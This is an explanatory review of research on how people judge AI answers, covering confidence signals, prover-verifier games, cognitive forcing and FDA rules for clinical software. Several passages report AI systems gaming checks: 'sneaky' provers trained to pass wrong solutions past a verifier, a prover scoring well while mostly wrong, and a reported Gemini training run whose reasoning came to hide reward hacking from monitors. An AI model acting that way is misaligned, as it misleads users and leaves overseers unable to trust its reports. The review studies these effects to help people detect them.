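Language models have some information about which of their answers are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability that a model assigned to its answer with how likely people thought the answer was to be right after reading the model's explanation. On AUC, the ranking measure used for the medical models, the three language models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones. People's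 estimates scored 0.59 or 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' usual explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in their probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People were also less confident in answers that opened with "I am not sure" than in those that opened with "I am sure". To simulate an assistant that chooses such phrases according to its own probabilities, the researchers kept only the judgements where the phrase and the probability happened to match. In these judgements, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely.

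People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people replaced a model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Bansal's team had found the same problem with low-confidence answers. A warning may still help people who can look elsewhere or put off the decision. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are several generations old.

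Better wording cannot give users more information than the model's confidence contains. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is getting the average error rate right, from discrimination, which is telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on three-quarters of questions and reports 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help the user tell which answers are wrong. The paper also describes a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it has to discard more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, the user would receive fewer than 40 answers, about two of them wrong, and most of the withheld answers would have been right.

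## Training models to write solutions that people can check

Developers can train a model to set out its working so that mistakes are easy to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-4 family. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any error. A legible solution does not have to describe how the model found its answer, so it is closer to a justification than to a faithful explanation.

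The researchers first trained a model by rewarding it only for correct final answers, regardless of how legible its solutions were. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and solved the same problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

### A game between a large model and a small one

In a prover-verifier game, a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a small model (the verifier) scores them. The main experiment used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, as a stand-in for a reader who is less capable than the writer. Each round has two phases:

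1. The researchers train the verifier on right and wrong solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to give the right ones higher scores. They already know the answers, so nobody has to read the solutions.
2. They train the prover in two roles, which it takes on according to an instruction. In the helpful role, it earns most for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns most for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

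The next round starts with a fresh verifier, whose training examples include the latest sneaky solutions. A trick that worked in the last round is now likely to fail, so the sneaky prover needs a subtler one.

The two roles match two requirements that Kirchner and colleagues borrow from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. The researchers prove that, with idealised players, the game has a stable outcome exactly when both requirements hold. Neural networks are not idealised players, so in practice training aims for a verifier that is hard, rather than impossible, to fool.

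The reward that worked best compares each solution with the prover's other attempts at the same problem. The scores in this example are invented.

| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong but convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right but muddled | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
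| Wrong and muddled | −0.9 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct but muddled solution gets a lower reward than a wrong but convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart by that alone and training did little to teach it to look for errors.

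The gap in size between the two models also mattered. The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had a ten-thousandth, the prover's solutions became incoherent. One prover, asked how old a girl's father was, wrote a long passage about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the answers were accurate but the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Better settings might have fixed both problems.

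### What people could check and what it cost

The researchers then paid 75 people to judge solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution, and collected 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model heavily trained only for right answers as on less optimised solutions. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly from round to round. By the end, they were as good at judging its solutions as those of the starting model, which had learned its style from mathematics written by people.

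During the game, the prover learned to satisfy a small model, and no person rated its solutions. The benefit still carried over to human readers, which surprised the researchers.

The game produced a less accurate model than training for correctness alone did, and Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness, a tax of 20 percentage points. These figures imply that the starting model was right about 40% of the time.

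A tax of that size means twice as many wrong answers, 40 in 100 instead of 20. Suppose readers of the legible model caught every wrong answer, while readers of the other model accepted everything. The first group would have 60 right answers and 40 unanswered questions, and the second would have 80 right answers and 20 errors they did not know about. The legible model would be the better choice if an unnoticed error did more harm than a right answer did good. Real readers miss some errors, which makes the legible model less useful than this example suggests.

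The human results apply to readers in a hurry. Someone with ten minutes might have worked through the less legible solutions too. The experiment also left out about a third of the problems in each round, because the prover's sampled solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect.

There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. In a pilot study, people's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, but the study had only ten judges. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so their accuracy may have fallen because they grew tired.

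In another variant, the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for high scores from the verifier, which is close to training for approval. In the early rounds, the prover eventually learned to score well while getting more than 80% of the problems wrong. Adding its wrong solutions to the verifier's training made this harder, but the pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions.

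### One model to solve and another to explain

In the original game, the prover has to use the same text to work out its solution and to present it to the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that this might account for some of the tax, since a person may also do worse when solving a problem in polished prose than when using scrap paper.

Kim and Lee used separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. They first trained the solver only to get right answers, then stopped changing it. The translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it, and is penalised if its final answer differs from the solver's. A sneaky translator, which is given the right answer so that it can avoid it, tries to make the verifier accept wrong answers.

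They tested this on 1,024 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game probably exaggerates the advantage. That game's tax was about 35 points here, compared with 20 in the original experiment, and Kim and Lee note that their version did not let the prover reason before writing its proof. The solver was also a small 2023 model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters.

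Making the solver's errors visible is harder than keeping its accuracy, because a translator that copies the final answer keeps the solver's accuracy automatically. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They left testing the translations on people for later work.

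Such a test would matter most for the 43% of problems that the solver gets wrong, where the translator has to write up a wrong answer. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward for a convincing text even when the answer is wrong, so it has the same job as the sneaky translator. The experiments reduce the reward for the most convincing defences of wrong answers, but they penalise unconvincing ones even more. Readers therefore depend on the verifier having become so strict that no convincing defence of a wrong answer exists.

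Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer, even if it doesn't describe how the solver reached that answer. A translation that replaces a lucky guess with a tidy derivation could still count as faithful.

### Scoring a justification by the errors it exposes

Zhu and colleagues offer a way to test whether texts like these help readers catch errors. Their balanced verifiability score starts with a reader who sees only a question and an answer and judges whether the answer is right. A reader then judges the same answer with the model's justification. The first judgement and the truth together sort the answers into four cells:

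| | Judged correctly without the justification | Judged wrongly without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The reader should still accept it | The reader should now accept it |
| **Wrong answer** | The reader should still reject it | The reader should now reject it |

The score is the share of correct judgements with the justification in each cell, averaged over the four cells:

score = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

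If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts everything judges 90% of its answers correctly. The same reader's balanced score is only 0.5, because they score 1 in both cells for right answers and 0 in both cells for wrong ones. Unlike the false trust rate, the balanced score does not rise just because a model makes fewer mistakes.

The more accurate models' lower scores came mostly from the cells for wrong answers. Tulu 3.1's score in the bottom right cell fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after preference training. A drop of that size in one cell lowers the balanced score by less than 0.03, so readers who look only at the average can miss a serious loss in the cell that matters most to a user who is about to accept a mistake. Scores in the cells for wrong answers are also the least certain for strong models. Each benchmark had 200 questions, so a model that is right on 95% of them has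 only ten wrong answers to divide between two cells, unless it answers each question several times.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the justifications without changing the answers. Some methods only reworded the justification, for instance in simpler language or as numbered steps. Another compared the answer with other answers to the same question and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. For factual questions, they also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim and mark the doubtful ones in the text. The table shows how much the balanced score changed.

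| Questions and method | Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic: simpler wording | −0.080 | −0.059 | −0.058 |
| School arithmetic: comparison with other answers | +0.027 | +0.048 | +0.083 |
| Common misconceptions: simpler wording | +0.026 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Common misconceptions: comparison with other answers | +0.007 | −0.069 | −0.027 |
| Common misconceptions: claims checked by a stronger model | +0.069 | +0.038 | +0.026 |

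For all three models, simpler wording made arithmetic errors harder to catch. Its effects on other questions were small or inconsistent. Each method with a consistent benefit added information that the original justification lacked. Comparing answers works for arithmetic because if two derivations disagree, at least one is wrong. It works less well for facts, perhaps because a model can repeat the same misconception in every answer.

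Having a stronger model check the answers helped on both sets of factual questions, but a user with access to such a model could just ask it the question. The method makes more sense when checking a claim is easier than finding the answer, or when the checker can consult documents that the first model did not have.

Rewording answers to sound uncertain did little. The researchers ranked answers by the model's own confidence and reworded the least confident ones. The gains were mostly below 0.02, and rewording every answer usually worked about as well.

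Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as the readers in all these comparisons. They checked the models' judgements against those of the 19 students on only 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. Agreement was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each percentage is based on 152 judgements, so the difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance. The results in the table come from school arithmetic and factual questions, which the check did not cover. The scores are therefore better evidence about what helps small models catch errors than about what helps people.

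### Training that changes only what the model writes

When training rewards a model for how its text looks, the model may change the text without changing its behaviour. Models sometimes learn to earn a reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. This is called reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

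Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related words appeared, fell by 61% over the run. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

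The amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change in wording, although two runs are little evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The prover-verifier game partly protects against this problem because the researchers know the right answers, so a helpful prover cannot earn a high reward by hiding that its answer is wrong. But they check only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step still earns the full reward if the verifier misses the fault. On questions with no known answer, the reward would depend almost entirely on how convincing the text is.

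In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues argued for a separate translator partly because pressure on a model's reasoning could encourage it to hide its intentions. Developers can then train the presentation without training the solver's reasoning, so anyone monitoring the system can still read that reasoning. The user, however, sees only the translation.

### What a machine-checked proof can settle

In computer-checked mathematics, the verifier is an ordinary program that needs no training. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unless the program has a bug or an axiom is false, it will reject any attempted proof of a false statement, however persuasive the author is. The prover-verifier game can only approximate this property, called soundness.

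Formal proof checking removes much of the trade-off for questions that someone can state formally. A developer can reward a model for every proof that passes, without asking whether a person would find it clear, because passing shows that the result is right. Separating the solver from the translator also becomes much safer, because a translator that turns an informal solution into a formal proof cannot make a wrong theorem pass by writing it up well. Some of the trade-off remains, since a model may find the right answer and fail to write the formal proof.

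The proof establishes only the statement the author wrote down, which may not be what the user asked. Two sneaky solutions published by OpenAI show the difference. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution gets Shawna's age right but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. A program that checks arithmetic would reject this. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The program would accept both calculations because the arithmetic is correct, even though the solution has replaced "three times as old" with "five times as old".

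Someone therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the question. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, and for an age puzzle it takes a few seconds. It is harder for a large computer program, because the statement of what the program should do can be long and leave out something the user took for granted.

A formal proof can run to thousands of lines of Lean and establish that a theorem is true without helping a mathematician understand why. A student who wants to understand the result also needs a readable account. An error in that account would mislead the student, but the theorem would still be true.

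Many questions that people bring to AI systems depend on facts that can't be formally proved. A program can prove that the coast road is the fastest route on a given map, but it can't prove that the map is up to date. Nor can it prove that a patient has pneumonia, even if it can prove that a risk model never lowers the patient's predicted risk because of asthma. Kirchner and colleagues mention recognising a face, which people do easily but can hardly justify in words, let alone in formal steps.

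Formal checking may still help with parts of such questions, including whether a system has followed a user's advice. A program can test the driver's condition, "no low bridges", against every bridge on the route. If the map records the heights correctly, the driver can know that the van will fit without trusting the assistant's explanation.

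## Systems that delay or withhold the recommendation

A clear solution or a formal proof helps only people who look at it. Designers can delay the recommendation or leave it out, so that people have to think before they agree. Delaying it is one form of cognitive forcing, which helped in some of the reliance studies. Cognitive forcing comes partly from medicine, where a checklist or a pause can make a doctor consider another diagnosis.

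### Deciding first, waiting or asking

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 crowd workers saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour, choosing each from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing an ingredient that had little carbohydrate.

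In one condition, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In another, they had to decide first and could then revise their answer. In a third, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a fourth, they had to click a button to see it. Each person worked under two conditions, one of which could be having no AI. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to replace.

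| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but on the meals the AI got wrong, its users still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so by the accuracy identity from the reliance studies, users must have been right less often when the AI was right, about 67% of the time instead of 72%. The three forcing formats did not differ significantly.

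Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, though the evidence is partly indirect. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but their trust and wish to use the system were often not significantly lower. The other evidence is a correlation, in which people who trusted or liked a system more caught fewer of its mistakes. That could happen with any design, since trusting people probably check less.

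The team also split participants by their "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and its best replacement) from 2% to 11% in the higher half. In the lower half it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But both halves improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient (21 and 17 points), so it is less certain that forcing widens the gap between them. The higher half trusted and liked the forcing formats less than the immediate ones, while the lower half's ratings did not differ significantly.

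Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people wrote a reply based on a document, with help from an AI that sometimes made things up. Those who first wrote their own version used less of the AI's text, but the AI's errors still lowered the quality of their replies.

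*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. In two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, people could check a complete answer fairly easily, as they could with the highlighted path in the maze experiments, so withholding part of it may have made checking harder.

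### Evidence without a recommendation

In all three forcing formats, the system can still give the user an answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that systems should often withhold the answer. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and offers evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, and only three chose Bluster.

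Miller argues that a recommendation gives the person a second task. A doctor already has to work out which disease fits a patient's symptoms. Once a program names a disease, the doctor also has to judge the program, and an ordinary explanation helps mainly with that second task. The doctor may fixate on the named disease and accept or reject it without properly considering any other. Miller cites the meal experiment among the evidence, but grants that the studies in which people ignored explanations mostly involved lay participants with little at stake.

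The next premise is that people decide by forming hypotheses and weighing evidence about them. Miller cites research in which experts use intuition to find a few likely options, then test each one. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

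Miller concludes from these premises that a system should help people test their own hypotheses, an approach called evaluative AI. In a mock-up for skin lesions, the program narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the program lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour). The doctor chooses which diagnosis to examine, whereas the two-sided arguments that Palod's team tested all concerned one answer the model had already given.

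The two premises are not enough to support the conclusion. People who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, as Miller admits, and weighing evidence will probably take more effort than reading a recommendation. Miller hopes that having control will make people engage with the evidence. A shortlist is also a kind of recommendation, since a doctor given three diagnoses can fixate on them and miss a fourth. Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions made by someone who is accountable and has time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions made in bulk. The programme's foundations are still being developed. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building it on formal models of argument, so that several AI systems could debate the hypotheses.

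### Experiments with house prices, word puzzles and injured children

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people whether a house's price was low, medium or high, given six facts such as its age and location. The program gave each fact a weight:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact | this price) / P(fact | other prices)]

If 30% of medium-priced houses are as old as this one and 10% of the others are, the ratio is 3. Its logarithm is positive, so the age counts in favour of "medium". A ratio of one third would count just as strongly against it.

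One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without being told which price it concerned. The third saw evidence about all three prices but no prediction. The program's prediction was wrong for half of the 12 houses.

| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence about the hidden prediction | Evidence about every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
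| Agreed with the program when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Evidence about every price made people disagree more often and more selectively. They agreed with right predictions 22 points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points when they saw the prediction, and they took no longer. Hiding the prediction without giving evidence about the alternatives had no such benefit, because people couldn't tell what the evidence was for and mostly relied on their own knowledge.

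However, anyone who adds up the evidence can work out the program's prediction, because with equal numbers of houses in each price band, the program in effect picks the price with the highest total weight. People who rely on this evidence can still be misled by it. For one house, the evidence pointed to "medium", and all the participants chose that, although the actual price was high.

A later experiment found less benefit. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who saw only a recommendation, and they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9.

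Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a difference in how much evidence people demand before saying yes. They measure this with a formula from signal detection theory:

*c* = −½ × [Z(hits) + Z(false alarms)]

Hits are the share of real themes that a person accepts, and false alarms are the share of absent themes that they accept. Z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone with 50% hits and 16% false alarms has a *c* of about 0.5, which means they lean towards saying no. A plain recommendation lowered *c* by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. With evidence alone, *c* did not differ significantly from its value in the group without AI.

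They call this shift a hidden bias, but the baseline in their analysis was 1.16, a strong leaning towards no, so recommendations moved people closer to neutral. That would be harmful if it made a forensic analyst quicker to accuse a suspect, though it could be useful in screening, where missing a case does more damage than a false alarm.

Withholding a recommendation might do the most harm when people have no time to weigh hypotheses. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 clinicians on 12 simulated emergencies involving injured children. The clinicians listened to a report of about 90 seconds, then had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had either no AI, a display that organised the findings, or the same display with recommendations at the end, which were right 75% of the time. The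 odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI. With the organised findings alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence against withholding than it first appears. The difference between the two AI displays was not significant, and in about a third of the decisions, clinicians moved on before the recommendation appeared. Answers they settled on before it appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% with the findings alone, even though the two displays were identical until then. So the recommendations probably explain only part of the advantage. In the 203 decisions where clinicians could see a correct recommendation, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times.

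Other studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review suggest that people in a hurry stick to whatever comes first. They adjust too little when a prediction they see first is wrong, and they are less willing to accept a recommendation after making their own decision. One study found that under time pressure, showing the recommendation first made people faster, with about the same accuracy.

Withholding the recommendation may still help people learn. The same review cites a nutrition experiment in which people who saw only explanations learned more than people without AI, while those who saw recommendations after deciding learned nothing measurable. According to Le and colleagues, the AI was always right, so the experiment could not show what people learn from a system that makes mistakes.

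### Learning when to speak

Asking people to decide first also gives the system their initial judgment. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used this judgment to choose when to give a recommendation. They had 1,096 crowd workers assess 50 defendants each, estimating the risk that each defendant would commit another crime or miss their court date if released before trial. An algorithm also estimated the risk. A second program decided whether to show the person the algorithm's estimate, based on that estimate, the case and the person's own first estimate.

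Noti and Chen trained the program on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment, along with what each defendant went on to do. Suppose a person put the risk at 20% and the algorithm put it at 40%. The algorithm's advice could have helped if the defendant broke the release terms, because its estimate was closer, but could have done harm if the defendant kept to them. The program looked for patterns that separated these cases. In the new experiment, it was right 74.1% of the time about whether to show the algorithm's estimate, and it showed the estimate in 37.0% of cases.

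The scores below are averages of 1 minus the squared error, so 1 is perfect. "Perfect timing" used the real outcomes, which no working system could know in advance.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Estimates adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Always, after deciding | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| When the program judged it useful | 0.781 | 73.5% |
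| With perfect timing | 0.825 | 72.3% |

On a measure that squares errors, people did better with selective advice than with constant advice, but the algorithm alone did better still, scoring 0.801. On a measure that does not square errors, people with selective advice scored 0.622, ahead of both people with constant advice (0.578) and the algorithm (about 0.60). Whether people with selective advice outperformed the algorithm therefore depends on how much weight large errors receive.

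People were more than twice as likely to adopt an estimate exactly as given if they saw estimates only some of the time rather than every time. Well-chosen timing explains little of this difference, since people adopted randomly timed estimates almost as often. Among those who received estimates at random times, people who happened to get fewer also followed them more. If people give more weight to rare advice, they may also find a selective system's mistakes harder to resist.

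Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. When Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as high risk, people given selective advice wrongly classed 22.9% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38.0% under constant advice. But they missed 51.4% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 41.8% under constant advice, so a court would have to decide whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

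### An AI summary above or below the reviews

A website can reduce a summary's influence without hiding it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four products, including a camera and a dog leash, for a friend. People rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and once more after seeing whichever they had not yet seen. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to make them clearly positive or negative.

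A summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its direction on a five-point scale when shown before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when shown after them. The reviews had similar influence in either position, and could reverse an impression the summary had made. People ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28%.

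Placing the summary after the reviews would protect shoppers from misleading summaries but also weaken accurate ones. A good summary of thousands of reviews might deserve more influence than four individual reviews. The experiment had no right answers, so it can't show which order leads to better purchases, but it does show that placing the summary first, as Amazon does, gives it more influence than shoppers realise.

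### When withholding pays

Let *a* be the system's accuracy. Suppose that delaying or withholding its recommendation makes people right more often by *u* on the cases where it is wrong, and less often by *l* on the cases where it is right. If a right answer is worth *V* and the extra attention costs *C* per decision, withholding pays when:

*V* × [(1 − *a*) × *u* − *a* × *l*] > *C*

The person's own accuracy affects *u* and *l*, because people who are good at the task recover more answers where the system is wrong and lose fewer where it is right. In the meal experiment, forcing gave a *u* of 19 points and an *l* of about 5, while removing the AI gave a *u* of 41 and an *l* of about 32. The table applies these rates to systems of different accuracy.

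| System's accuracy | Immediate suggestion | Forcing formats | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 47% | 44% |
| 75% | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| 90% | 66% | 63% | 41% |

At these rates, forcing improves accuracy only if the system is right less than about 79% of the time, and removing the AI improves it only if the system is right less than about 56% of the time. The limit is similar in the house-price experiment, where showing evidence alone would have beaten showing the prediction only if the program was right less than about 76% of the time, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction had found the right price. These limits are rough because people would probably behave differently with a much better or worse system.

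When a system is right 75% of the time, delaying or withholding its recommendation adds about one right answer per 100 decisions. If users have to wait 30 seconds each time, those 100 decisions take 50 minutes longer. The improvement isn't worth the extra time when choosing a side dish, though it might be when choosing a cancer treatment.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to help. Suppose a system is right in 90 of every 100 cases, but in only five of the ten where it is least confident. At the rates above, delaying every recommendation would lose two or three right answers per 100 cases. Delaying only those ten would gain about 0.7 of a right answer and add five minutes of waiting. This works only if the system's confidence identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong.

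## Medical recommendations for clinicians and for the public

In the United States, some medical software can be exempt from device regulation if it gives health professionals the time and information to judge its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, and may require the maker to get clearance or approval before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided they can "independently review the basis" for those recommendations.

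### Four conditions for the exemption

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the law. A program escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
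3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the program.

A program that matches a patient's records to practice guidelines and lists treatments for kidney failure can qualify, but one that reads X-rays cannot, even if it explains its results well.

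For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state which inputs the program needs, how they built and tested it, and on what data. The program should also show relevant facts about the patient and note any that are missing. In the kidney example, the program describes how the patient's details match the criteria in the guidelines. The agency says that seeing how the logic applied to this patient helps a professional understand the recommendation, but much of what it recommends concerns the program in general. The editable pneumonia model would show a doctor exactly how each fact changed the score. An opaque model could apparently meet many of the same recommendations with good documentation and a sound justification, without faithfully explaining any single output.

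The fourth criterion is also about what the software is intended to do. The FDA says developers may need usability tests in some cases, but it does not ask every developer to show that professionals catch the program's mistakes.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. In September 2026, the agency still listed the January text as final. The guidance is not binding, but developers can use it to see when the agency intends to enforce the law.

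Under the previous guidance, from 2022, a program had to offer a list of options to qualify. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), from the law firm Covington, reports criticism that this forced developers to add artificial choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course. The FDA still holds that a program with a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets all the other criteria. A program may therefore recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

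This tolerance can depend on the program's own medical judgement. In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists several diagnoses but may give only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If it wrongly rules out the alternatives, the doctor sees only the wrong diagnosis. In the house-price experiment, people resisted wrong predictions better when they saw evidence about every possible answer, and a program that gives a single diagnosis doesn't offer that comparison.

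The other change concerns urgent decisions. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by FDA staff, explains that the agency used to consider urgency under the third criterion and now considers it only under the fourth. The agency illustrates the boundary with paired examples.

| The FDA tolerates a single output that | The FDA still regulates a program that |
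|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events | Predicts such an event within 24 hours |
| Chooses a course of care for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery from near real-time measurements |

Urgent software failed the criteria before the move and still does, but now it cannot benefit from the new tolerance, which excuses only a failure of the third criterion. The FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss something the system did not flag. By this reasoning, the software that recommended transfusions for injured children, with 30 seconds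 to decide, would be a device.

### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

The exemption assumes that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation can catch a bad one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using models that analyze chest X-rays. Such models are devices because they fail the exemption's first criterion, but the assumption about clinicians is the same.

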